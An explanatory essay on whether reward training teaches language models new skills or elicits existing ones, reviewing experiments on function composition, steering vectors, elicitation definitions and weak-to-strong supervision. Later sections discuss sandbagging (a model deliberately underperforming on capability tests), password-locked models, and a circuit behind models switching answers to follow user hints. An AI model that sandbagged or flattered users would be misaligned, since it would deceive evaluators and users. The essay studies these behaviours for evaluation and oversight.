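A model can therefore fail at a composition because it doesn't know which primitives to use in which order, or because it can't carry out a sequence it knows. Choosing a sequence often takes few bits. With 25 functions there are 25⁴ = 390,625 chains of four, so about 19 bits are enough to specify one. Some of the functions in the best-known experiment of this kind are near duplicates, and *Compositional Self-Improvement* (2026) cuts that list to 21, which lowers the figure to about 18 bits. Judged by task complexity, a model that has the 25 functions is within 19 bits of every such chain, but it may still never complete a chain that is given in full in its prompt.

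Choosing is harder when every problem calls for a different chain and nobody says which. Sun, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *OMEGA*, trained models to find the greatest common divisor of two whole numbers and, separately, to find the roots of polynomials. Then they asked for the greatest common divisor of two polynomials, such as

x⁵ + x³ − x² − 1 and x⁴ − 3x² − 4.

The first equals (x² + 1)(x³ − 1) and the second (x² + 1)(x² − 4), so the answer is x² + 1. Each step is easy for someone who can factorise, but the model has to recognise that factorising will help. On problems like this, Sun and colleagues found only limited gains from training on the separate skills. *Can Language Models Compose Skills In-Context?* (2025) similarly concludes that models learning from examples in the prompt need to recognise that a task is composite and match each skill to its step.

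### Rewarding chains of two

The strongest case for calling a composition a new skill comes from an experiment in which the model never has to choose which skills to combine. In *From f(x) and g(x) to f(g(x))*, Yuan, Chen and colleagues (2025) wrote 25 functions that transform strings and gave them meaningless names. One of them, func_16, removes repeated neighbouring letters, turning "tihess" into "tihes". Another reverses a string, so applying func_16 and then this function to "tihess" gives "sehit".

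The experimenters first taught Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct the functions one at a time. The model read a function's definition and worked out its output for a given string. The experimenters kept the correct solutions, deleted the definitions from the prompts, and fine-tuned the model on the result, so that it would learn to apply each function from its name alone. In the next stage, they gave the model only names, as in the chain func_2(func_16(x)), and rewarded it for a correct final string. They built the training chains from one group of functions and the test chains from another.

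Further training with rewards on single functions brought the model's accuracy on them to about 90 percent. If its mistakes at each step were independent, it should have solved 81 percent of the chains of two and 73 percent of the chains of three. But it solved fewer than 25 percent of the chains of two and almost none of the longer ones. By contrast, training with rewards on chains of two raised accuracy on chains of three from 5 to about 30 percent, and on chains of four from 1 to about 15 percent, although the model had not trained on either.

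Yuan and colleagues define new skills as new reasoning strategies that let a model solve previously unsolvable problems by systematically combining existing abilities. They give several reasons for thinking that their model acquired one:

- Before the rewards, more than half of the model's answers to chains of three ignored the composition altogether, and most of the rest misread its structure. Afterwards no answer ignored it, and the most common fault was a mistake inside a single function.
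- More sampling did not close the gap on long chains. On chains of five, the rewarded model led by 4 points with one attempt and by about 25 points with 1,024.
- The training helped on another task, Countdown, in which the model must combine given numbers into an expression that equals a target. Rewards on string chains raised accuracy on three-number puzzles from about 17 to 35 percent, but only if the model had first learned the basics of Countdown.
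- Fine-tuning on the model's own correct solutions to chains of two did far less. It reached 15 percent on new chains of two, against 64 percent with rewards, and never exceeded 2.6 percent on chains of three.

The second reason is weaker than it looks. Suppose that a model which has finished one function goes on correctly to the next 10 percent of the time. A chain of five functions has four such transitions, so the model completes the chain in one of every 10,000 attempts on average, and the chance that at least one of 1,024 attempts succeeds is about 10 percent. If training raises the chance of each transition to 80 percent, a single attempt succeeds 41 percent of the time. The trained model would still do far better than the original at 1,024 attempts, even though training had only made an existing habit more common. Errors within the functions would lower all these figures without changing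 the argument.

There is also evidence that the model already had the habit before the rewards. Yuan and colleagues report that it could by then solve many chains of two when given up to a thousand attempts. Llama's pretraining data also included a great deal of computer code, which often nests one function inside another. The first stage of Yuan and colleagues' training may even have hidden an ability to handle such code, because they fine-tuned the model on about 116,000 solutions that each involved a single function. One could check this by giving the original Llama the function definitions and asking it to work through a chain.

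What the rewards added also depends on the readout. A short script could split a chain into its functions and ask the model to apply them one at a time, passing each answer on to the next question. If the model is right about single functions 90 percent of the time, this might solve as many as 73 percent of the chains of three, more than twice what the rewarded model achieved without the script. The true figure would be lower, because some functions produce longer strings than the model had practised on. The same script would work for every chain and contain nothing about any function, so it would supply far less than a circuit for the telephone directory would. Before any rewards, the model could carry out chains only with the script.

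### Rewards that did not start composition

In *Select and Improve*, Krishnamurthy, Huang and Rajaraman (2026) got a different result with Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, a much smaller model. They invented a number system with eleven elements, represented by arbitrary symbols whose meaning changed from problem to problem. In some problems, the model was given a starting number and a list of operations and had to find the result. In others, it was given the result and had to find the starting number. A model can work forwards, applying the operations in order, which suits the first kind of problem, or backwards, undoing them from the end, which suits the second.

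The experimenters fine-tuned one copy on forward solutions, one on backward solutions, and one on a random mixture, then rewarded all three for solving problems with six to nine operations.

| Strategies in the examples | Before rewards | After rewards |
|---|---|---|
| Forward only | 57.0% | 58.3% |
| Backward only | 24.5% | 50.8% |
| Both | 47.0% | 95.7% |

The model that could already use both strategies quickly learned which to use for which problem. The others never developed the strategy they lacked, though the backward model improved from 38.9 to 96.0 percent on the problems that suit its own. Krishnamurthy and colleagues report no new strategies and conclude that rewards select among existing ones and improve them.

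Krishnamurthy and colleagues tested composition by joining several problems so that the answer to one became part of the next. They used rewards to train two copies of the model on joined problems with three to five parts. One copy had already seen worked examples with two parts, and it improved substantially. The other had seen only single problems and did not improve at all, although it had the skills for each part. They acknowledge that this result is in tension with the string experiment, in which the fine-tuning before the rewards contained no chains.

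The difference in starting points may explain it. Both teams used a reward-training method that samples a group of answers to the same problem and reinforces those that score above the group's average, so it reinforces nothing when every answer fails. Suppose that a model makes the link between two parts correctly once in a hundred attempts and makes no other errors. It will solve a two-part problem 1 percent of the time, so about 15 percent of groups of 16 will contain a success. It will solve a three-part problem once in 10,000 attempts and a five-part problem once in 100 million. The string experiment trained on chains of two with groups of 16 answers. Krishnamurthy's team started at three parts with groups of eight, so their model may have produced almost no correct answers to learn from.

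### Two measurements before training

Qu (2026), in *Primitives and Paths*, tested this kind of explanation directly. Qu proposes to make two measurements of a model before any reward training. Full-solution support is the chance that the model produces a complete correct solution within the largest practical number of samples, which is Li and Liu's accessible support applied to whole solutions. Primitive coverage measures whether the model can do each part when somebody supplies the right input and names the operation. If the model does part j correctly with probability qⱼ, then

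primitive coverage = the smallest of q₁, q₂, …, qₘ,

because one unreliable part can spoil the solution.

If coverage and support are both high, Qu expects rewards to amplify what the model already does. If coverage is high and support is low, the model has the component skills but can't combine them, and rewards will help only if it sometimes succeeds by chance. If both are low, the model probably needs to learn a component skill first. High support with low coverage suggests a measurement error, since a model that solves a problem must have the skills the solution requires.

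The experiment used two operations on five-digit strings. F moves the first digit to the end, and G adds 3 to the first digit, keeping only the last digit of the sum. Applied to 48213, F gives 82134, and G then gives 12134. Each problem called for two to four operations and included both F and G, so there were only 22 possible sequences. Qu fine-tuned copies of three small models, some on F alone and others on F and G separately. Some copies also received 100 or 300 worked examples of mixed sequences. Qu tested each copy on 150 new problems, with 64 samples per problem, and then applied the same reward training to every copy.

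| Model | Examples before rewards | F alone | G alone | pass@1, before → after | pass@64, before → after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | F and G | 100% | 100% | 0 → 0% | 0 → 0% |
| Qwen3-1.7B | F, G and 100 chains | 100% | 100% | 6.4 → 45.2% | 18.0 → 48.2% |
| Qwen3-1.7B | F and 300 chains | 97% | 0% | 0.3 → 17.2% | 3.3 → 37.6% |
| Gemma-3-1B | F and G | 100% | 100% | 0 → 47.6% | 0 → 50.0% |
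| Gemma-3-1B | F, G and 100 chains | 100% | 100% | 54.8 → 97.9% | 63.3 → 99.1% |
| Gemma-3-1B | F and 300 chains | 100% | 0% | 0.1 → 23.4% | 2.0 → 24.2% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | F and G | 100% | 100% | 0 → 0% | 0 → 0% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | F, G and 100 chains | 100% | 100% | 4.6 → 31.1% | 7.3 → 32.2% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | F and 300 chains | 95% | 1% | 0.5 → 39.9% | 9.3 → 55.1% |

After learning F and G separately, all three models did each perfectly, but none chained them correctly in 9,600 attempts. Both Qwen models stayed at zero after reward training, which is consistent with Krishnamurthy's experiment. Gemma rose from zero to 47.6 percent, which seems similar to the result with strings.

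Gemma's success rate had not started at zero. Qu found in the training records that it had solved 6 of the 2,000 training problems at least once in 64 attempts each. That is roughly one success in 20,000 attempts, which is probably too rare to show up on the 150 test problems but was apparently enough for the rewards to build on. Qu looked at these records only after seeing the result, so this is an explanation for one model, not a confirmed prediction. Gemma's final scores are averages over three runs, and they hardly rise when it gets 64 attempts per problem instead of one. Either it solved about half the problems nearly every time and the rest almost never, or some runs learned to solve the problems and others did not.

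When asked to apply G by itself, the copies trained on F and 300 chains failed almost every time. Yet they produced some correct chains that contained G, and rewards made those chains much more common. By the measure of primitive coverage, they lacked a primitive that they were using. A plausible reason is that they had first practised on prompts with a single operation, which was always F, and kept answering such prompts with F. Whether a model has a primitive therefore depends on whether researchers test it alone or look for it in the model's solutions. Since having a whole skill also depends on the readout, researchers can't settle what counts as new by first listing the parts that a model has.

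Full-solution support also predicted the effect of rewards better than primitive coverage did. Only one of the three models improved with full coverage and no observed successes, while all three improved with almost no coverage and a few successes. Qu acknowledges that the experiment does not show that coverage improves a prediction based on support. Learning the operations separately still helped, because it made the chains easier to learn. After training on a hundred worked chains, the copies that had learned both operations scored between 4.6 and 54.8 percent before any rewards, while the copies that had learned only F stayed at zero even after rewards.

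### Results in other tasks

Several other groups have confirmed that mastering individual skills does not by itself enable a model to combine them. In *Compositional Reasoning in Language Models under Reinforcement Learning Post-Training*, Yu He, Yingxi Li and colleagues (2026) rewarded models for operations on data structures, such as inserting an item into a list or a search tree. Training on single operations improved performance on those operations but did little for sequences of mixed insertions and deletions, while training on sequences improved both. The pattern held for models from three families. It was most extreme in a task that required working on separate branches and then merging the results. Models did the individual steps almost perfectly, but even after training on single steps, their accuracy on the full task fell quickly to near zero as the problems grew.

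There is also evidence that models need both skills when the task involves knowledge instead of string operations. In *Atomic Skills are the Prerequisite*, Cheng, Yin and colleagues (2025) asked questions that combine a memorised fact with one given in the prompt. For example, the prompt may name a magazine's new editor, and the model has to remember who her business partner is. After fine-tuning on each skill separately, a model correctly answered 35 percent of mixed questions whose pattern of relations appeared in the training data for such questions. Training it with rewards on mixed questions then nearly doubled its scores, but the same training was far less helpful for models that had practised only one skill.

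Cheng and colleagues argue that the rewards created a new ability, because the rewarded model stayed ahead even when each model had 512 attempts. When they first fine-tuned the model on mixed questions, the rewarded model's lead disappeared by about 32 attempts, and they call this amplification. But they found that just 50 mixed questions significantly improved the model that had both skills separately, whether they used rewards or worked examples. Donoway and colleagues would probably call such fast learning elicitation. The two tests therefore seem to give opposite results for the same model on the same task.

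Composition does not always need rewards. In Qu's experiment, 300 worked chains brought the Gemma copy that knew F and G to 96 percent before any reward training. The poor result in the string experiment came from fine-tuning on the model's own correct answers. Abdulsalam, Patel and Saxe (2026) observed a weakness of that method in detail in *How New Reasoning Strategies Emerge in RL Post-Training*. A solution may contain an invalid step and still end in the right answer, and fine-tuning on correct answers copies the invalid step too. Reward training also uses failed solutions, so it tends to suppress steps that are more common in them than in successful ones.

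They could see this because they had pretrained a small model from scratch on an artificial grammar and could check every step it took. The grammar's rules replace short strings with single letters, such as "ae" with "c" and "bc" with "a". The model had to reduce a long string to one letter within 256 tokens. On the harder problems, applying one rule at a time would take too many tokens, so the model needed shortcuts, such as turning "bae" directly into "a" by combining the two rules above. Its pretraining data contained no such shortcuts.

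On the two hardest levels, with 16 problems each, the pretrained model solved none of the problems in 1,024 attempts per problem. After reward training, it solved problems at those levels within 16 attempts. The records show that it first got better at single rules, then discovered shortcuts, and then reused them repeatedly. Shortcuts appeared reliably only if the pretraining data had contained runs of consecutive reductions. The same number of reductions scattered among other steps did not have this effect.

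Abdulsalam and colleagues repeated the experiment with Qwen3-4B, using the task of simplifying logical circuits. They first taught it to remove one gate at a time. It then solved 39 of 40 problems short enough to finish this way within the token limit, but rarely solved longer ones, even in 1,024 attempts. After reward training, it solved 27, 20, 6 and 4 out of 40 at four increasing levels of difficulty, with 16 attempts each, and every success used a valid shortcut. It also correctly used one shortcut that the training had never required. This is good evidence that the model had learned a reusable operation, since the variable names changed from problem to problem. However, only the token limit had put the longer circuits out of reach. The model removed single gates so reliably that, with more tokens, it might have solved many of them that way without reward training.

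In these tasks the model mostly learned to carry out a sequence of steps, but in Countdown puzzles it has to choose the sequence. In *How Does RL Post-training Induce Skill Composition?*, Park, Kaur and Arora (2025) used these puzzles to separate two abilities that experiments on chains do not distinguish. A model can extend a familiar procedure to longer problems, as when it goes from chains of two to chains of four, or it can build an unfamiliar structure from familiar parts at the same length. To test the second ability, they removed every training puzzle that required the pattern A/B + C or any of 14 related patterns, and rewarded Qwen2.5-1.5B for solving the rest.

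| Use of the pattern A/B + C | Before rewards | After rewards |
|---|---|---|
| In all answers | 1,335 | 5,705 |
| Correctly, on puzzles that call for it | 127 | 5,631 |

The base model could already write expressions of this form, but it seldom did so when they were the solution. After training on other patterns, it nearly always did. The rewards changed how often the model chose the pattern when it applied far more than they changed its ability to write it. Park and colleagues suggest that the base model had at most a very weak ability to tell when the pattern applied.

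A puzzle with three numbers has at most 108 valid expressions and one with four has at most 2,304, so picking one takes about 7 or 11 bits. But the model has to pick a different expression for each puzzle, and a method that does this reliably for new puzzles amounts to much more than 11 bits. Some structures are also harder to choose than others, even when they are no longer. Expressions that begin with a simple term, such as A/(B − C/D), were harder to learn than those that begin with the complicated part. In A/(B − C/D), the model has to commit to the division before it has worked out the divisor.

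### Where the facts end and the word begins

The two sides agree on most of the facts more closely than their titles suggest. Yuan and colleagues and Krishnamurthy and colleagues both found that a model can have the parts of a task and still fail at the whole, and that training with rewards can extend the composition of two parts to longer chains. *From Reasoning Traces to Reusable Modules* (2026) reports the same for a version of the string task in which the outputs of several functions can feed into another. Training with rewards improved composition at different depths, using material that fine-tuning on examples had supplied.

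The two teams describe this extension differently because they count different things as new. For Yuan's team, a model has a new skill if it used to fail at chains of five, even with about a thousand attempts, and now completes some of them. For Krishnamurthy's team, only a reasoning pattern that was absent from the earlier training would be new. By that standard, a model that already completes some chains of two and learns to complete chains of five has improved a pattern it already had. Each team could accept the other's scores and still apply its own description to the other's successful runs.

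They do disagree about whether rewards can start composition when the earlier fine-tuning contained no examples of it. Qu's results suggest that this depends on whether the model ever succeeds during training, so a longer search or easier first problems might have changed the outcome for the two Qwen models. Experimenters can test this by varying the number of samples. Establishing what pretraining contributed is harder. Abdulsalam and colleagues object that the string experiment started from a large pretrained model, which makes it hard to separate learning to compose from amplifying compositions the model had already learned. They avoid this problem in their own experiment by using a small model and generating all of its pretraining data.

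Even in this case, people can disagree about whether the skill is new. They can all inspect the rules the small model saw, confirm that "bae" to "a" was not among them, and find when in training the shortcut first appeared. If a skill is new when the model has never seen or used it, then the model learned a new one. Someone who counts a skill as old when it follows from known rules in two steps will disagree, but has to explain why the same reasoning doesn't credit a model that has mastered NAND with every Boolean function.

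## What precise question a test can answer

Two people can agree on everything in a model's training record and still disagree about whether its skill is new, partly because "was it already there?" combines three questions. The question of reach is whether the model can get to a given score with a given method and budget. The question of source is whether the information the model now uses came from pretraining or from the new training data. The question of mechanism is whether the model does the task with features and connections it had before.

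For a password-locked model that recovers after training on one solved problem, all three answers agree. They differ for the invented telephone directory. Qwen3-8B reached a perfect score with a rank-64 correction, so the directory was within its reach, but every digit came from the new data. The model may still look up the numbers with the machinery it already used for other facts, though nobody has checked. In Abdulsalam and colleagues' artificial grammar, the shortcut from "bae" to "a" follows from two rules in the pretraining data, so the information was not new, but the model had never used it in a single step.

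An experimenter can settle a question of reach by trying the method. To settle a question of source, she has to control what the training data contain. Deeb and Roger tested models on facts they had left out of the retraining, and Mao and colleagues rewarded answers at random. These methods show that an ability came from earlier training, but not which parts of the model produce it. To settle a question of mechanism, she has to find a component, compare it before and after fine-tuning, and interfere with it, because a component can be present without affecting the model's output.

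### Machinery before and after fine-tuning

Venhoff, Arcuschin and colleagues (2025), in *Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When*, studied nine pairs, each consisting of a base model and a "thinking" model made from it, which writes out long reasoning before it answers. Four of the thinking models came from fine-tuning by reward. Four came from distillation, which here means fine-tuning on reasoning written by a stronger model, and one came from demonstrations followed by rewards. For each pair, the experimenters built a hybrid:

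1. They sorted the thinking model's activations, averaged over each sentence of its reasoning, into 5 to 15 categories. These correspond to kinds of reasoning step, such as checking a result or going back to an earlier step.
2. For each category, they trained a vector that pushes the base model towards that kind of step when a program adds it to the base model's activations.
3. The base model then wrote the answers, with its parameters unchanged, while the thinking model read along. Wherever the two would have chosen different next tokens, the program used the thinking model's activations to pick a category and added that category's vector to the base model.

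Venhoff and colleagues measured how much of the gap between the base model and the thinking model the hybrid closed. For the reward-trained pair with 32 billion parameters, the base model scored 69.5 percent on GSM8K, the hybrid 95.5 and the thinking model 97.2, so the hybrid closed about 94 percent of the gap. For the distilled pair of the same size, it closed 32 percent. Over three mathematics tests, the hybrids closed an average of 76 percent of the gap for the reward-trained pairs. Venhoff and colleagues report 11 percent for distillation, but their table yields that figure only if the model trained in both ways is included. Without it, the four distilled pairs average about 8 percent. They conclude that rewards mostly teach a model when to use reasoning steps that the base model can already perform, and that distillation teaches it new ones.

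The thinking model gives the hybrid a lot of help. Venhoff and colleagues reply that the program steers too few tokens to dictate the answers, only 5 to 12 percent in the reward-trained pairs. That argument is not strong by itself, because even a few steered tokens can carry enough information to specify an answer. If the program steers 50 tokens out of 500 and picks one of 15 categories each time, its choices of token and category can carry more than 400 bits, and a numerical answer may need only ten. Their control experiments are more persuasive. When the program picked categories at random in two of the pairs, the share of the gap closed fell from about 77 percent to between 20 and 28 percent. A warning that the base model was about to go wrong therefore explains only a minor part of the gain. The distilled pairs also show that vectors of this kind cannot install every ability. But a hybrid's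 failure is weak evidence of new machinery because, as the experimenters acknowledge, they may not have found the right vectors.

Other studies suggest that "machinery" is too coarse a word. *Reasoning-Finetuning Repurposes Latent Representations in Base Models* (2025) reports that a vector computed from a base model's activations made the reasoning model backtrack, but not the base model. The reasoning model had apparently learned to use an existing representation for backtracking. Venhoff and colleagues' vectors may have worked on the base model because they were trained to affect it. *Thinking Sparks!* (2025) reports a clearer change. After training on mathematics, some attention heads (the components that move information between tokens) became critical, although they had been negligible in the base model.

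The evidence on mechanism and source fits together best for one bad habit, in which a model answers a multiple-choice question correctly but switches to a wrong option when the user adds "I think the answer is B." Many researchers blame the training that turns base models into assistants. *Many Biases, One Circuit* (Gupta, Zhang and Jin, 2026) traced the habit to a few attention heads. In three of five models, resetting eight heads to their outputs without the user's hint reversed 69 to 92 percent of the switches, while resetting eight random heads reversed at most 8 percent. Most of the base models already followed such hints in plain text. Copying some of the base model's weights for these heads into the finished assistant barely changed its behaviour, so the assistant training had not put the habit in those weights.

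They then fine-tuned the Llama-3.1-8B base model on about 200 ordinary assistant examples. In chat format, it followed hints at least about as often as a model that other developers had fine-tuned on 939,000 examples. The 200 examples contained no hints, so they could not have taught the model to follow them. Resetting the eight heads that Gupta and colleagues had found in Meta's finished assistant undid 54 to 73 percent of the switches. Later reward training made the hints more influential in 12 of 13 comparisons, apparently by changing how strongly the model used the existing heads.

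Gupta and Gupta (2026), in *Context-Grounding Gains Are Mediated by Pre-existing Machinery*, obtained a partial result of the same kind for a useful behaviour, following evidence in the prompt. They found a direction in the starting model's activations associated with this behaviour. Adding that direction to the activations produced 35 percent of the gain from direct preference optimization, which fine-tunes a model on pairs of better and worse answers. The other 65 percent may also come from machinery the model already had, but the experiment does not show that.

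### Making the question of reach exact

Qu calls it ill-posed to ask in the abstract whether reward training creates new capabilities, and proposes asking instead what further training can do from a given starting state. To make that question exact, an experimenter has to specify six things:

- the model M, with its exact parameters
- the task distribution, meaning the possible problems and how often each comes up
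- the score s that counts as success on new problems
- the class of methods, such as prompts, repeated sampling or fine-tuning by examples
- the budget of samples, examples, trainable parameters and computation
- a control model M₀ that lacks the relevant pretraining but otherwise resembles M as closely as possible.

Let R(M) be the highest score that any method in the class can get from M within the budget. The ability is then elicited, relative to that method and budget, if

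R(M) ≥ s > R(M₀).

If both models reach s, the method may have supplied the ability, as the two-layer probe supplied the exclusive-or. If neither does, the ability is out of reach at this budget, but a larger budget might change the result.

Without the control, the definition would count every successful lesson as elicitation. No pretraining text contained the invented telephone directory, so M lacks the relevant pretraining and serves as its own control. R(M) therefore equals R(M₀), and the condition cannot hold however well M learns the numbers. If the control were a network with random parameters, the directory would probably count as elicited, because that network would also have to learn to read the questions within the same budget. That result would show only that M's knowledge of English came from pretraining.

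A good control is therefore hard to get. The cleanest way is to pretrain two models on the same text, but leave the relevant material out of one model's copy. This is expensive, and related material is hard to remove completely. An earlier checkpoint, a copy of the model saved partway through pretraining, costs much less but lacks much more than the skill. With small models, experimenters can teach one copy the skill and give another copy different training.

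Nobody can observe R directly, because someone may always find a better method. If M reaches s, the half of the condition about M is settled, apart from sampling error. If M₀, the control, fails to reach s, the conclusion that it can't is only provisional. The failure is weak evidence if the experimenter tuned the method carefully for M and then ran it once on M₀.

Even a correct verdict does not settle where an ability came from or how it works. Suppose M learns from eight examples to answer "dax" for even numbers and "blick" for odd ones, while a control that never learned about odd and even numbers fails. By the definition, M's ability is elicited, even though the two words came from the examples. The comparison shows that pretraining made the difference between success and failure at this budget, but not that pretraining supplied everything M uses or that M would use the ability unprompted.

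### Four answers about one model

Qu's experiment used two copies of Qwen3-1.7B and two operations on five-digit strings, F and G. One copy had learned F and G separately, and the other, the control, had learned only F. Every problem was a chain that included both operations.

| Method | Copy taught F and G | Copy taught F only |
|---|---|---|
| 64 samples per chain | 0% | 0% |
| Separate prompts for F and for G | 100% and 100% | 100% and 0% |
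| Reward training | 0% | 0% |
| 100 worked chains, then reward training | 45.2% | 0% |
| 300 worked chains, then reward training | 98.8% | 17.2% |

Four tests of whether the copy taught both operations could already do the task gave different answers, but the answers don't contradict one another because the tests differed in task, method or budget. Sampling and reward training alone suggest that it could not, while the separate prompts and reward training after a hundred worked chains suggest that it could. The separate prompts tested single operations rather than a chain of them. The other three methods used chains but gave the model different amounts of help. Zero successes in 9,600 samples means that the average success rate was probably below about 0.03 percent, and reward training alone did not succeed within 150 updates in any of three runs. Neither result rules out success after a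 hundred demonstrations.

If the required score is 40 percent, and the method and budget are a hundred worked chains followed by reward training, the copy taught both operations passes and the control fails, so the ability counts as elicited. With 300 worked chains, the conclusion depends on the required score. Only the copy taught both operations reaches 50 percent, but both copies reach 10 percent, so if 10 percent is enough to pass, the experiment no longer shows that the ability depended on earlier practice with G.

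The ability came from both sources, since earlier training supplied G and the model learned from the worked chains how to combine operations. The control has a flaw, because learning to answer every single-operation prompt with F may have made G harder for it to learn. A stricter control would have practised F and an unrelated operation, so that the two copies differed only in whether they had learned G.

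### What an evaluator has to bound

Someone who must decide whether a model is safe to release needs to know how much it can be made to do on a budget like that of the people who might misuse it. In Redwood Research's *When does capability elicitation bound risk?*, Josh Clymer defines a capability evaluation as a procedure that yields an upper bound on how models will score on some measure of risk in a particular deployment. The measure might be the number of hidden weaknesses a model inserts into a company's code each month. The evaluator chooses a similar but safer task, gets the best performance she can from the model, and extrapolates from that result to the real risk.

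One of the two reasons Clymer gives for such a test is to bound what people could make the model do. The test team stands in for the adversary, so it has to be at least as capable. A hundred full-time contractors might plausibly outmatch any lone terrorist, but no team can stand in for everyone who will ever study a published model. A company can repeat the test as methods improve, whether it keeps the model on secure servers or publishes the parameters, but it cannot take back a model it has published.

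When deciding whether to publish a model, it hardly matters whether a stranger would be eliciting a dangerous ability or teaching it, because the harm is the same. A control is still useful for comparing the new model with the best one already public. If the public model reaches the same dangerous score on the same budget, publishing the new one adds little to the risk.

The other reason is to bound what the model might do by itself if it performs worse in tests than in use. It might do so deliberately, which researchers call sandbagging. Clymer argues that fine-tuning can remove the underperformance only if a model that holds back on the test tasks also holds back on the training tasks, and the training penalises and eliminates this behaviour. If the two sets of tasks are alike, the model may learn the skill during training. Even GPT-2, a small model from 2019, could probably learn to misbehave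 whenever a certain date appears. If the tasks differ, the model may hold back only on the test. An evaluator who wants elicitation without learning therefore has to accept a greater risk of missing a skill the model already has.

If a test is meant to set an upper bound on a model's ability, overestimating is usually the safer mistake. But a test that tends to overestimate is a poor way to find out whether the model was hiding anything. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black et al., 2025) found that training on a single correct demonstration restored full performance in models made to underperform, but sometimes also improved models that weren't hiding any ability.

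Every experiment also gives only a lower bound on reach, while the evaluator needs an upper bound. Human demonstrations may be too few, and they may use strategies that work less well for the model than others would. Tests on password-locked models help to check an elicitation method, but only up to a level of performance that the experimenters already know how to produce. Clymer suggests leaving a margin of safety for imprecise elicitation. Its size should depend on how much scores have risen in the past with better methods, and on how much harm a mistake would do.

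### Whether a student's gain came from the weak labels

When a strong student trained on a weak supervisor's labels outperforms that supervisor, a researcher may want to know whether the student used what it learned in pretraining or whether the labels alone could have produced the gain.

A student could outperform its supervisor without already knowing the answers if the supervisor's errors are random. Suppose 70 percent of the labels are correct and each group of 11 similar questions has the same answer. A student that can see which questions are similar, but knows nothing about the answers, could take the majority label in each group and be right about 92 percent of the time. *Quadratic Weak-to-Strong Generalization in Random Feature Networks via Random Matrix Theory* (Oliveira and Paquette, 2026) analyses students whose features are random, so no pretraining has shaped them. In one idealised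 case, the student's error is proportional to the square of its teacher's. If the constant were 1, a teacher with an error of 0.1 would produce a student with an error of 0.01.

In a side experiment, Burns and colleagues trained linear probes on one model's activations, using two sets of labels with the same error rate. Probes trained on labels with random errors did much better than their labels. Probes trained on labels from another probe, which had access to only some of the same features, could imitate its errors and gained little. A gain is therefore better evidence that the model already had the knowledge when the label errors are predictable than when they are random.

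Another control is to give the same weak labels to a student that lacks the relevant pretraining. Yao and colleagues did this with 154 checkpoints of Pythia-6.9B and 317 of OLMo-7B, using much smaller models as supervisors. The task was to judge which of two answers was more helpful or less harmful. They froze each checkpoint and trained only a linear classifier on top. Roughly the first 15 Pythia checkpoints did not beat the supervisor, while later ones did, so the labels alone were evidently not enough for this kind of student. But the earliest checkpoints can hardly process English, so their failure doesn't show that the later ones already had a concept of helpfulness.

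A second copy of the weak model would be a useful control student. If it gains as much from the labels as the strong model does, the strong model's extra knowledge is not needed to explain the result. The researcher should also compare the students on the questions that the supervisor gets wrong. In *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, the strong students correctly answered most of the questions that the supervisor got wrong and the ceiling model got right. But without a control student, we cannot tell how much of this came from averaging out the supervisor's errors.

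Checking that the student never saw the answers in pretraining is worthwhile but doesn't solve this problem. Burns and colleagues used an old image classifier, AlexNet, to supervise a model that had learned from images without class labels. The student reached 64.2 percent accuracy, compared with 56.6 for AlexNet and 74.9 for the same model trained on correct labels. The student cannot have memorised the classes beforehand. It may already have had features that separate them, or it may have smoothed out some of AlexNet's mistakes. Testing a student with random features would help show which.

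### Whether the verdict adds anything to the result

The verdict "elicited, relative to a hundred worked chains and reward training" adds something if it helps to predict what will happen with data, methods or tasks that nobody has tried. Otherwise, it only repeats that one copy of Qwen3 scored 45.2 percent and the other scored zero.

If the hundred chains mainly taught Qu's model to combine operations it already knew, a different hundred should work about as well. A few chains should also be enough to bring in a third operation that the model has learned separately. Given the results on the separate prompts, a script that feeds the model one operation at a time should solve nearly every chain with the copy taught both operations, and none with the copy taught only F, which gets G wrong every time. If these predictions failed, "elicited" would be a misleading summary of the scores, even though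 the definition would still apply.

Some readouts have already passed a test of this sort. Yao and colleagues found that the accuracy of linear probes on a checkpoint was a better predictor than pretraining loss of how well the checkpoint would later learn from weak labels. In their best case, probe accuracy accounted for about 90 percent of the variation between checkpoints.

Conclusions about mechanism can also be tested on new cases. Gupta and colleagues selected attention heads using several kinds of misleading hint, then tested them on a kind they had left out. In the two models they studied, resetting the heads reversed 60 to 98 percent of the answer switches caused by the new kind. Outside multiple choice, however, the same heads contributed only modestly to the models' tendency to agree with users, so changing them may not do much to reduce flattery in ordinary conversation.
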